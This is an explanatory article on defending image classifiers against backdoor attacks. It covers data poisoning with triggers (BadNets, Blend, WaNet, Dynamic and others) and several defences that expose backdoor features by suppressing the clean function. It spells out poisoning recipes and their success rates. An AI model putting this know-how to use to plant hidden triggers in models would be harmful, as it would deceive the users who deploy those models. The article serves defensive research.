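# Exposing hidden backdoors by separating backdoor features from clean features before removal

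## What is a hidden backdoor, and why separate it before removing it?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model that makes it give an output an attacker chose in advance when an input carries a trigger. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels, a word or a transformation of the whole input. On ordinary inputs, the model behaves as its users expect. Attackers usually plant the rule by altering part of the training data, and it is stored in the model's numerical parameters, where nobody can read it directly. Researchers usually test backdoors on image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed number of classes.

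In *BadNets*, an early example of a hidden backdoor, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of US traffic signs on data that included stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, but its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean data. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

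Training is expensive, so people gather data from strangers, pay a service to train their model or download a finished network, and they can end up with a backdoored model as a result. In *Expose Before You Defend*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) count all three as routes for an attack. Someone who poisons a public dataset controls only some of the samples, while a dishonest training service controls the data, the training procedure and the weights it returns.

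### From poisoned images to a deployed model

CIFAR-10, the dataset in most of the experiments, has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, ran the plainest attack on it. The attacker takes 5,000 of the images, a poisoning rate of 10%, overwrites a patch of three by three pixels in each with a small grid, and changes the label to class 0, "plane". Class 0 is the target label. One can write the triggered image as

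$$x_b = x \odot (1-m) + \Delta \odot m,$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\Delta$ the trigger pattern, $m$ a mask that says where the pattern goes, and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. For the patch, $m$ is 1 at nine positions and 0 everywhere else, so more than 99% of the picture stays as it was.

A ResNet-18, a common type of image network, then trains as usual for 200 passes (epochs) through the data. Its clean accuracy (CA), the accuracy on ordinary test images, is 93.40%. Its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images from other classes that it assigns to the target label, is 100%. These figures depend somewhat on the set-up; in the 2024 paper, the same kind of attack gave a CA of 90.90%. A buyer who tests the model only on clean images sees a good classifier and deploys it, because images without the trigger don't activate the backdoor. Gu and colleagues had shown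 this earlier with handwritten digits, where their backdoors raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points.

Nor does the attacker need 5,000 images. With 500 the ASR was still 99.96%, and with 250 it was 99.18%.

A small fixed patch is the easiest trigger to imagine and among the easiest to find. Other attacks spread the trigger over the image, vary it from image to image, or work on the network's internal representation. The table lists six types, with the results Li and colleagues (2023) obtained on CIFAR-10 before applying any defence.

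| Type of attack | Usual name | What the attacker does | Poisoning rate | ASR | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | BadNets | Puts the same small grid on every poisoned image | 10% | 100.00% | 93.40% |
| Blended image | Blend | Mixes a second pattern into the whole picture | 10% | 100.00% | 93.10% |
| Full-image signal | SIG | Adds a repeating sine wave to the background, without changing labels | 8% | 90.86% | 94.59% |
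| Warping | WaNet | Bends the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it | 10% | 99.10% | 93.67% |
| Input-dependent trigger | Dynamic | Generates a different trigger for each image | 10% | 99.97% | 91.36% |
| Feature collision | FC | Optimises images so that their internal features collide with clean ones | 8% | 100.00% | 94.67% |

### The defender's position

In this line of work, the defender has the finished model and can read and change all of its weights. The defender also has a small set of trusted clean samples, called the defence data, which is typically 1% of the size of the training set, or 500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender does not know the trigger, the target label, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. Li and colleagues (2024) add the usual assumption that the defence data follow the same distribution as the training and test data. This is reasonable for a firm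 that outsourced training on its own dataset, but harder to meet for someone who downloaded a model from a public repository.

A neuron is a unit that takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. Its output is called its activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron with ReLU is active when its output is above zero and dormant when it is zero. In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from only a small region of the previous layer. The neurons in a channel share one block of weights, called a filter, which the network applies at every position. In the literature, "pruning a neuron" often means deleting an entire channel. A feature is a property of the input that activations encode, such as an edge or a patch of colour in early layers, or a wing in later ones.

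Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If that probability is 0.99 the loss is about 0.01. A uniform guess among ten classes gives about 2.3, and as the probability approaches zero the loss grows without limit. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest. Gradient descent, the normal way to train, steps against that direction:

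$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},$$

with $\theta$ for the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. Gradient ascent replaces the minus by a plus, and so makes the model worse at whatever the data define.

### Two tasks in one network

A backdoored model has to fit both its main task and the backdoor into one set of weights. Gu and colleagues explain that an attacker would ideally build the backdoor as a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but cannot do so because the buyer fixes the architecture. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes this as multi-task learning, except that the main task and the backdoor task share one output layer instead of each having its own.

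Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, wrote the training loss accordingly as a sum, one term for the clean samples $D_c$ and one for the poisoned samples $D_b$. The 2023 and 2024 papers, which share their first author with it, go a step further and divide the parameters as well:

$$\min_{\theta=\theta_c\cup\theta_b}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta_c),y)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_b}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta_b),y).$$

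Here $f$ is the network and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over samples. $\theta_c$ are the parameters responsible for the clean function (the ordinary task), and $\theta_b$ are those responsible for the backdoor function (the response to the trigger).

Every image, clean or poisoned, passes through the whole network, so no training run computes the first term from $\theta_c$ alone. Both papers also allow the two sets to overlap. If each set were the entire network, the equation would hold for any backdoored model. The split is therefore meaningful only with the further claim that the overlap is small enough for a defender to damage one set and largely spare the other.

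If that claim is true, the defender can get around the main difficulty, which is that there is no direct way to find $\theta_b$ without triggered samples. The defender does have clean samples, and can use them to suppress $\theta_c$ and see what is left. Li and colleagues (2024) call this backdoor exposure, which means changing the model to suppress its clean function while keeping its backdoor function.

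### Reasons to expect that the two parts come apart

In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, the user rejects any network whose accuracy on a private validation set falls below a threshold. The attacker never sees that set, so the backdoor must preserve the network's behavior on clean inputs in general. Li and colleagues (2023) infer from this that the backdoor task and the clean task are highly independent. The inference is weaker than it may seem, because a validation set only tests outputs on clean inputs, and a network could pass with both functions thoroughly mixed in its weights.

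*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the gradients of the backdoor task and the clean task tend to be orthogonal in backdoor attacks. When they are, a small gradient step that lowers the loss on triggered inputs barely changes the loss on clean inputs. The paper's own attack uses a single poisoned sample, and its bounds on clean-data error imply that the attack has a limited effect on the clean task.

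There is also direct evidence from activations. In the traffic-sign detector, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active if and only if the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, saw the same pattern in face and speech recognition. They reasoned that a network that learns a backdoor while still working on clean inputs must have had spare capacity, and that the backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs barely activate. To test this, they ran clean data through each network and deleted channels of the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active. By the time clean accuracy had dropped by slightly more than 4%, the attack's success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Backdoor neurons are often dormant on clean inputs, but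 they don't have to be, since the same paper constructs an attack that puts the clean and backdoor behaviours on the same neurons.

The remaining argument is that networks tend to learn triggers faster than clean content. A trigger is a simple cue that predicts the label, so the network doesn't need to recognise the object. Li and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss fell much faster on poisoned images for all nine attacks, and was almost zero after two epochs for all but SIG, feature collision and an attack on latent representations. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) offers an explanation for supervised training (training on labelled examples). The network learns the trigger from the poisoned samples and the meaningful content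 from the clean ones, more or less independently, and the trigger is simpler. In the paper's experiments, a stronger trigger had little effect on clean accuracy.

However, features learned at different times may not be stored in different parts of the network. A network might learn the trigger in the first two epochs, then build the clean function on some of the same filters. Separability is best treated as an assumption that exposure can test. If it holds for a given model, a procedure that reduces CA to chance should leave ASR high. If ASR falls too, the procedure has not separated the backdoor features from the clean ones.

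### Exposing the backdoor before acting on it

Defenders usually run a detector or a removal method directly on the suspect model. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign arbitrary images to that class. In the original model, this search covers clean and backdoor features together, and Li and colleagues (2024) attribute poorly reconstructed triggers and missed attacks to that entanglement. Most removal methods operate without information about the trigger or the target label.

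Dormancy also protects a backdoor against the most obvious remedy, fine-tuning on clean data. Neurons that are inactive on clean inputs receive gradients close to zero, so fine-tuning hardly changes them. When Liu and colleagues tried it, the attack on face recognition disappeared, but the one on speech still succeeded 43.5% of the time, down from 77%, and the one on traffic signs 92.1%, down from 99.1%. Their combination of pruning and fine-tuning did much better. But when Li and colleagues (2023) tested that combination against a wider set of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was still 56.45%, though they were comparing it with their own method.

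Exposing the backdoor first adds a step before detection and removal. The defender makes the backdoor function stand out, then passes the result to a detector or uses it to decide which filters to prune. The separation can happen in the weights, in the features or during training.

To separate the features in the weights, the defender alters the model itself. Clean unlearning, for instance, applies gradient ascent on the defence data until the model loses its clean function. The resulting exposed model is for analysis, not deployment, because it classifies badly and still responds to the trigger.

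Separation in the features works on the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) does this inside a detector. For each possible target class, a learned mask picks out the class's own features. As the detector searches for a trigger, it penalizes candidates whose features point in a similar direction to these, which steers the search towards features the class does not normally use.

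Li and colleagues (2021) assume that a defender acting during training has full control of the process but does not know which samples are poisoned, or how many. Because the loss falls early on poisoned samples, the defender can use it to pick out suspicious samples while the model is still learning. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024) adds a second output branch to the network to do this. The branch isolated poisoned samples with nearly 98% precision after two epochs, whereas its isolation of clean samples took almost ten epochs to converge.

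## How does unlearning a few clean samples expose a backdoor?

Clean unlearning (CUL) is ordinary training in reverse, run briefly on very little data. The defender computes the suspect model's loss on the trusted images, using their correct labels, and changes the weights to increase that loss.

Li and colleagues introduced this step in 2023 as the opening stage of a removal method, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP). There the objective is simply

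$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_d}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),y),$$

where $D_d$ is the defence data. Unlearning in RNP acts on individual neurons, whereas the next stage adjusts only one number per filter to win back accuracy, and so finds the filters to prune. The 2023 paper already noted that the half-finished, unlearned model could help other defences. Li and colleagues (2024) made that use the centre of a new framework, Expose Before You Defend (EBYD). They gave the step its present name and added a cap on the loss.

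In *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, Min, Pham and Sun (2024) also maximise the loss on a small clean dataset to expose neurons that are excessively sensitive to triggers. They follow this with a relearning phase.

### The procedure

For CIFAR-10, the procedure that the EBYD paper describes in prose comes to this:

1. Set aside 500 clean images as defence data.
2. Take a batch of 128 of them and compute the average cross-entropy loss.
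3. Take one step of gradient ascent on all the weights, with a step size of $\eta = 0.01$.
4. Repeat for up to 20 passes through the data, but stop as soon as accuracy falls below 10% or the loss exceeds 40.

In the code for the 2023 method, Li and colleagues draw 500 defence images at random from the CIFAR-10 training set, then randomly shift and flip them as in normal training. They do not balance the classes, so the number of images from the target class varies slightly around 50.

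Ten per cent is the accuracy of random guessing among ten equally common classes. Gradient ascent can push accuracy on the defence data below that, even to zero, because it makes the model systematically wrong. The threshold also has to change with the number of classes, since chance is 5% on the 20-class ImageNet subset in the EBYD experiments and 50% on a two-class sentiment task. A two-class model with 10% accuracy has kept its clean function, because swapping its answers would give 90% accuracy.

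The cap of 40 is much looser. At a loss of 40, the model gives the correct class a probability of about $4\times10^{-18}$. The cap prevents the loss from exploding, but in a normal run the accuracy threshold should end the process long before the loss gets that high.

### Two errors in the published formulas

Anyone who implements CUL from the formulas in the 2024 paper will get something else. The printed objective is

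$$\max_{\theta_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_d}\,\big|\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta_c\cup\theta_b),y)-\gamma\,\big|,$$

with $\gamma = 40$. Suppose that the loss starts at 0.1, as one would expect of a well-trained model. The absolute difference is then 39.9. Raising the loss to 1 shrinks the difference to 39, and lowering the loss to zero increases it to 40. Maximising the expression therefore trains the model to be better on the clean images. Only above 40 does the expression reward a higher loss, and there it does so without limit, which is the explosion that $\gamma$ was supposed to prevent. Minimising the same expression would do what the text describes, because it would raise the loss towards 40 and hold it there.

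The loop in the paper's pseudocode has the same kind of fault. It continues while clean accuracy is at or below the threshold or the loss is at or above the cap. A backdoored model on CIFAR-10 starts with over 90% accuracy and a low loss, so the loop ends before its first update and returns the original model. The loop should continue while accuracy is above 10% *and* the loss is below 40. The update line also refers to the general definition of exposure instead of the unlearning objective.

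These look like mistakes in the write-up of the method, since neither formula could have produced the accuracy losses that Li and colleagues report. They matter mainly to someone trying to replicate the work.

The appendix describes moving all of the network's original parameters $\theta$ in the direction of increasing loss, even though the maximum is written over $\theta_c$ alone, as if the defender could pick out those parameters. Any separation of $\theta_c$ from the other parameters therefore has to come from the gradient itself.

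### One run, pass by pass

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) published the log of an RNP run in *Code for ICML 2023 Paper "Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense"*, and the unlearning stage in that log behaves as described. The run used 500 defence images and a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. The accuracy threshold was 20%, not 10%.

| Pass | Step size | Loss on defence data | Accuracy on defence data | CA on test images | ASR |
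|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 97.8% | 93.4% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 96.4% | 92.1% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 87.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 67.0% | 75.9% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.01 | 1.48 | 45.4% | 40.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 3.10 | 29.2% | 39.5% | 100% |
| 12 | 0.001 | 4.88 | 19.8% | 33.7% | 100% |

The unlearning stage took under two and a half minutes, including the tests after every pass. Thirteen passes over 500 images, in batches of up to 128, updated the weights about 52 times. This reduced accuracy by almost 60 percentage points on the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images outside the target class, none of which were used for unlearning. Throughout, the trigger worked on every test image it was added to.

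The forgetting was incomplete. When the run stopped, the model classified 19.8% of the defence images correctly, compared with 33.7% of the test images. This is the reverse of ordinary overfitting, since unlearning raises the loss most on the images it uses. A defender who checks accuracy only on those images will therefore tend to overestimate how much of the clean function is gone. Keeping back some of the defence images for the check would help, but would leave fewer to unlearn. Li and colleagues accept that such light unlearning may be partial and consider it enough to expose the backdoor.

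The model's loss on the defence data was 4.88, more than twice the 2.3 of a uniform guess. On average, it was confidently wrong about clean images rather than guessing.

An ASR of 100% could mean that the unlearning left the backdoor weights alone, or that the model was so confident on triggered images that its confidence could fall a long way without changing their labels. We can't fully distinguish these explanations from the log. After the first pass, the loss was below 0.00005 on triggered images and 0.22 on clean test images, so the weights could have shifted noticeably before any triggered image changed its label. But the triggered loss was still below 0.00005 after the last pass, so any drop in confidence from the ascent was too small to show in the log's four decimal places.

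### Why the trigger can survive: a toy example

In general, a small ascent step on clean images changes the loss on triggered images by roughly

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{triggered}},$$

the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients are orthogonal, the triggered loss stays the same. If the product is positive, the step damages the backdoor along with the clean function, and if it is negative, the step strengthens the backdoor.

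A model with two weights is enough to see how this happens. It is an illustration and not a measurement of any real network. Let $x_c$ be the strength of the clean evidence in an image, such as the shape of a dog, and $x_b$ the activation of the feature that responds to the trigger. The margin of the true label over the target label is

$$z = w_c x_c - w_b x_b, \qquad w_c = 4,\quad w_b = 6,$$

and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. A positive margin means that the true label wins. A clean image with $x_c = 1$ and $x_b = 0$ has a margin of 4, and the model gives the true label a probability of 98%. Adding the trigger sets $x_b$ to 1. The margin becomes $4-6=-2$, and the target label wins with 88%.

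The gradients of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_c} = -\frac{x_c}{1+e^{z}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_b} = +\frac{x_b}{1+e^{z}}.$$

Gradient ascent adds a multiple of these gradients to the weights. The clean image has $x_b = 0$, so the gradient for $w_b$ is zero, and ascent lowers $w_c$ while leaving $w_b$ at 6. Once $w_c$ reaches zero, the model assigns each label a probability of 50% on clean images. On triggered images, the clean feature no longer counteracts the trigger, so the probability of the target label rises from 88% to 99.8%. This is the ideal case of exposure, and it requires the trigger feature to be zero on clean images.

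If the clean image also activates the trigger feature slightly, with $x_b = 0.3$, the margin starts at $4 - 1.8 = 2.2$. Ascent again lowers $w_c$, but it also raises $w_b$ by 0.3 for every 1 that $w_c$ falls, because a larger $w_b$ also makes the model more likely to misclassify this image. By the time $w_c$ is zero, $w_b$ has grown to 7.2 and the margin is $-2.16$. The model now assigns the clean image to the target label with a probability of 90%, even without a trigger. So when clean and trigger features overlap a little, unlearning can shift predictions towards the target label as well as remove the clean function.

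Images from the target class have the opposite effect on $w_b$. The trigger feature supports their true label, so their margin over a rival label is $w_c x_c + w_b x_b$, and ascent lowers both $w_b$ and $w_c$. In the toy model this effect is weak at first. With $x_b = 0.3$, a target-class image has a margin of 5.8 and changes $w_b$ only about a thirtieth as much as an image from another class does. If there are ten equally common classes, images from other classes also outnumber target-class images nine to one. The effect could matter more if the defence set consisted mostly of target-class images, so the defender, who doesn't know the target label, has good reason to draw from all classes.

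The factor $1/(1+e^{z})$ also explains the shape of the logged run. It is 0.018 at a margin of 4, so a confident model hardly changes. It rises to 0.5 at a margin of zero and approaches 1 as the model becomes confidently wrong. Ascent therefore starts slowly and speeds up as it succeeds. In the log, test accuracy fell 7 points over the first eight passes and 46 over the next two. Ascent needs a stopping rule because the gradient does not fade after that point, unlike in ordinary training, where steps shrink as the loss falls.

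The toy model is much simpler than a real network. Its features are fixed, whereas in a network ascent also changes the earlier layers, and with them $x_c$ and $x_b$. It also has only one wrong label, so any mistake is a prediction of the target class. A CIFAR-10 image outside the target class can be misclassified into eight other classes besides the target.

### The two properties claimed for exposed models

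Li and colleagues attribute two properties to a model after CUL:

- **Backdoor feature dominance:** backdoor features dominate what the exposed model does.
- **Backdoor label consistency:** the exposed model assigns the target label to any input, with or without the trigger.

They illustrate both with CIFAR-10 models, though how well the measurements support them is separate from the reason for expecting them. They again assume that the clean and backdoor functions are independent, which would let a model forget one and keep the other.

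That argument supports the first property better than the second. If the two functions were fully independent, clean images would not activate the trigger features, and removing the clean function would leave nothing to send those images to the target label. The toy model ends in a tie when $x_b = 0$ and drifts towards the target only when there is some overlap, as with $x_b = 0.3$. So label consistency seems to need some overlap between the clean and backdoor features, or some other bias towards the target, while dominance needs the features to be mostly separate. Both properties can hold when the overlap is small but not zero.

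Unlearning could also push a model towards a single label without a backdoor. For a wrong label $k$, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that label's score is $p_k$, the probability that the model currently gives it. Gradient ascent on the scores therefore raises each wrong label's score in proportion to $p_k$, so the most probable wrong label gains the most. Repeated over many images, this could make the model collapse onto one class. In a backdoored model, the target label may well start as the most probable wrong label, but a clean model could also collapse onto whichever class its errors already favour.

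The EBYD algorithm relies on the second property in its last step, where it takes the label that the exposed model predicts for the defence data as the suspected target label. The property also complicates the stopping rule. On a balanced ten-class test set, a model that assigns everything to the target label has an accuracy of 10%, the same as random guessing. On a defence set with 55 target-class images out of 500, its accuracy would be 11%, and the accuracy threshold would never stop the unlearning. The model in the logged run from 2023 cannot have had this property when the run stopped. The test set contains no images of the target class, so the 33.7% of images that the model still classified correctly all received other labels. That run used a looser threshold, however, and a longer run might have ended differently.

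### How much unlearning is enough?

The right amount of unlearning is hard to achieve, because the model loses its clean function quickly once accuracy begins to fall. In the logged run, test accuracy fell from 75.9% to 40.2% in a single pass. The step size then dropped to a tenth of its previous value, as scheduled, and accuracy fell only another 6.5 points over the next three passes. Stopping after pass 8 would have left most of the clean function in place, while keeping the larger step size could soon have pushed the model far past the threshold.

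Too much unlearning could lower RNP's final CA only by causing it to delete filters that the clean function needs, because RNP doesn't deploy the unlearned weights. In the log, the pruning stage starts again from the original model, with 93.4% accuracy, and uses the unlearned model only to decide which filters to delete. Too much unlearning might cause the wrong deletions if it damaged clean filters so badly that the recovery stage could no longer separate them from backdoor filters, but this is conjecture.

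The size of the defence set also affects how much unlearning happens in each pass, because a larger set means more updates. With batches of 128, a pass through 500 images makes 4 updates and a pass through 5,000 makes 40. One pass through the larger set therefore makes as many updates as the first ten passes of the logged run, during which test accuracy fell from 93% to 40%. If the defender checks the stopping rule only once per pass, as the log suggests, the model can go far past the threshold before the first or second check. Counting updates instead of passes, or checking after every batch, would avoid this.

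The amount of unlearning can also affect comparisons between methods. BackdoorBench's *defense.rnp*, the documentation for RNP in a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, lists a default clean-data ratio of 0.1, while the example in the original code uses 0.01. Running RNP in the benchmark with the default setting therefore gives it ten times as much data as in that example and, with the same batch size, ten times as many updates per pass. A poor result for RNP from such a run may be due more to this setting than to the method.

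## What other ways are there to suppress the clean function?

Gradient ascent is one way to make a backdoored model lose its clean function. Li and colleagues tried three others in their 2024 paper: fine-tuning on random labels, pruning the units that respond most to clean images, and making small adversarial changes to the weights. Another method, Unlearning-based Model Ablation (UMA), from a different group, removes the clean features of one class at a time.

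### Confusion fine-tuning

In confusion fine-tuning (CFT), the defender gives each clean image a random label $\hat y$ and then trains the model in the normal way, by lowering the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat y)}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),\hat y).$$

Li and colleagues fine-tune the network for fewer than 20 passes through clean data with random labels. They rely on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. They draw the labels from all classes, so on CIFAR-10 about one in ten is correct by chance. BaDExpert, a detector of triggered inputs, also fine-tunes on mislabelled clean data.

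The printed objective minimises $|\mathcal{L}-\gamma|$, with the same constant $\gamma$ as in the objective for CUL. If $\gamma$ were 40 here too, training would raise the loss on the random labels towards 40, driving the model away from the labels it is supposed to learn. The formula matches the description in the text if $\gamma = 0$.

Descent towards a wrong label and ascent away from the right one both lower the model's score for the right label, but their effects are largest at different times. When a model gives the true label of an image a probability of 98%, a step of ascent with learning rate $\eta$ would lower that label's score by $0.02\eta$ if the scores could move freely. A step of descent towards a wrong label would lower it by $0.98\eta$, about 50 times as much. CFT therefore starts with large steps and slows down as the model learns the new labels, so unlike CUL it can run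 for a fixed number of passes without a stopping rule.

Ascent and CFT also push the predictions towards different labels. Ascent pushes them towards the wrong label that is already most probable. CFT uses random labels, so a step changes the score of label $k$ by $\eta(1/K - p_k)$ when averaged over the draws, where $K$ is the number of classes. This pulls the model towards a uniform guess. The model should therefore be less likely to assign clean images to the target label after CFT than after ascent, and the defender may find it harder to identify that label from the predictions.

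In 2023, Li and colleagues tested a related idea in an ablation of RNP, their removal method. They replaced gradient ascent with fine-tuning on wrong labels, which they call "learning incorrectly", and measured the model after pruning. The table compares the results with those of normal RNP. CL is an attack that poisons images without changing their labels.

| Attack | CA after ascent | ASR after ascent | CA after wrong labels | ASR after wrong labels |
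|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.22% | 0.20% | 80.58% | 3.64% |
| SIG | 94.62% | 0.43% | 93.78% | 0.73% |
| CL | 91.92% | 8.87% | 71.12% | 4.00% |
| Dynamic | 90.18% | 15.24% | 83.33% | 76.06% |
| Feature collision | 90.93% | 1.80% | 80.23% | 17.33% |

Training on wrong labels reduced clean accuracy more than gradient ascent did against every attack, and it left most of the Dynamic backdoor in place. It lowered the ASR further than ascent only against CL, where clean accuracy fell to 71.12%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to ascent altering the most influential neurons, while descent tends to update all of them and repurpose some. Repurposing would be a problem for exposing the backdoor, because a network could use dormant backdoor neurons to memorise 500 arbitrary labels.

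The ablation does not directly test CFT, however, because its wrong labels were the RNP-unlearned model's predictions rather than random labels. If these predictions were mostly the target label, the fine-tuning taught the network to connect clean content with that label, which random labels would not do. In the 2024 paper, CFT with random labels, followed by recovery and pruning, left a Dynamic backdoor with an ASR of only 10.72%, though on a separately trained model.

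### Pruning the most active units

To expose the backdoor, Li and colleagues reverse the order of fine-pruning, which starts with the least active channels. They run clean data through the model and set the strongest activations to zero, so that the model loses its clean function first. They increase the pruned share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, looking for a model with an attack success rate of at least 90% and a clean accuracy of about 30%.

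A defender has no triggered images, so they can measure only clean accuracy (CA). The simplest substitute for measuring attack success rate (ASR) is to prune until accuracy on the defence data falls to 30% and hope that the backdoor has survived. It may not survive, because the pruned units are also missing when the model processes triggered images, which weakens any backdoor that relied on them. The coarse search adds to the risk, because accuracy may drop from 80% to 15% in one step. Reconstructing a trigger first and using it to measure ASR would be circular, because one reason for exposing the model is to reconstruct triggers better.

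Pruning had help in the published experiments that a real defender would lack, yet it still scored lowest of the four techniques in the 2024 paper on the Backdoor Exposure Metric, which compares the ASR kept with the CA remaining. Part of the gap comes from the stopping criterion, because a model that stops at 30% accuracy is still three times as accurate as random guessing.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quarantine*, choose the pruned model without using triggered test images. They use iterative magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero, retrains the rest and repeats. In their introductory example, a small ResNet with a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, the clean function disappeared long before the backdoor did. They found a network that still responded to the trigger with more than 99.97% of the weights gone. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, this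 takes about 37 rounds.

To find this network, they compare each pruned model $\phi_1$ with a copy $\phi_2$ that has had ten more steps of fine-tuning. They then move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and record the highest training error $\mathcal{E}$ on the way:

$$S = \max_{\alpha\in[0,1]} \mathcal{E}\big(\alpha\phi_1+(1-\alpha)\phi_2\big) - \frac{\mathcal{E}(\phi_1)+\mathcal{E}(\phi_2)}{2}.$$

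If the two ends have errors of 0.8 and 0.4 and the error peaks at 0.9 between them, the score is 0.3. Chen and colleagues expect a score near zero when there is no backdoor. In their example, the network with the highest score also kept the highest ASR among the very sparse ones.

This solves the selection problem by changing the threat model. The method needs no clean data, but it does need the training set, including the poisoned samples, and it retrains the network on that set repeatedly. Someone who downloaded a finished model can't do this. The retraining may also help explain why the network loses the clean function before the backdoor here, when fine-pruning usually removes the backdoor first. After every cut, the network is trained on the trigger again and can relearn it with the remaining weights.

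### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) keeps the idea of ascent but limits how far the weights can move. It goes back to Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, who multiplied each neuron's weights $w$ and constant $b$ by factors close to 1 and chose the factors that raise the loss on clean data most:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_d}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;(1+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b),y\big).$$

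With a budget of $\epsilon = 0.4$, no parameter can change by more than 40%.

Most modern image networks include BatchNorm layers, which shift and rescale each neuron's output to a standard range and then apply a learned scale and a learned shift. Multiplying a neuron's weights and constant by 1.4 therefore changes nothing, because the layer divides the factor out again. Wu and Wang perturb the learned scale and shift instead. This leaves few numbers to adjust, since by their count a ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but about 11 million weights.

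Changing a neuron's scale and shift can activate a backdoor without a trigger. For example, a neuron might have a scale of 1 and a shift of $-0.5$, and a clean image might give it a standardised value of 0.4. Its output before ReLU is $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, so the neuron stays at zero. If the scale increases by 40% and the shift shrinks by 40%, the output before ReLU becomes $0.56 - 0.3 = 0.26$ and the neuron is active. If it belongs to the backdoor, it pushes the model's prediction for the clean image towards the target label.

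Wu and Wang saw this effect in three ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10: a clean one, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-dependent trigger. At the same budget, both backdoored models made more errors than the clean one, and most of those errors went to the target label. The clean model also drifted towards class 3, but much less strongly. So a preference for one label isn't proof of a backdoor, and a defender would have to judge how strong the preference is.

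To expose the backdoor, Li and colleagues start from random perturbations at every BatchNorm layer and optimise them for one pass over the 500 clean images, with a step size of 0.2. With batches of 128, this takes only four updates, and the method clips the values back into the allowed range after each one. The random start may matter more than it seems, because ReLU passes no gradient through a neuron at zero. A random change can lift a dormant neuron just above zero, and the gradient can then push it further.

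The bound prevents the runaway loss that CUL needs a cap to avoid, but it doesn't specifically protect the backdoor. A channel's scale and shift act on everything that passes through it, so turning down a channel that carries both clean and backdoor features weakens both. Li and colleagues think the perturbations can interfere with backdoor features in this way. AWP's exposure scores also varied more between attacks than those of the other three techniques they tested, which fits that explanation but does not establish it.

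### Ablating one class at a time

*UMA* (Zhao, Li and Chen, 2024) has the narrower aim of improving detectors such as Neural Cleanse. The small pattern that such a detector finds for a class may not be a backdoor trigger, because clean models also have universal adversarial patterns, which exploit ordinary features of a class. An attacker can also make a trigger hard to distinguish from these patterns. UMA removes the ordinary features of class $k$ before it searches for a trigger that sends inputs to class $k$. An adversarial pattern then has little left to exploit, while a real trigger should still work.

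Let $z_k(x)$ be the model's raw score for class $k$, and $z'_k(x)$ the same score after ablation. UMA first computes $l_k$, the average of $z_k$ on images from all other classes, which is usually low. It then changes the model to minimise

$$\sum_{x\in X_k}\big|z'_k(x)-l_k\big|\;+\;\sum_{x\in X_o}\mathcal{L}(f'(x),y)\;+\;\beta\sum_{x\in X_o}\big\|z'(x)-z(x)\big\|,$$

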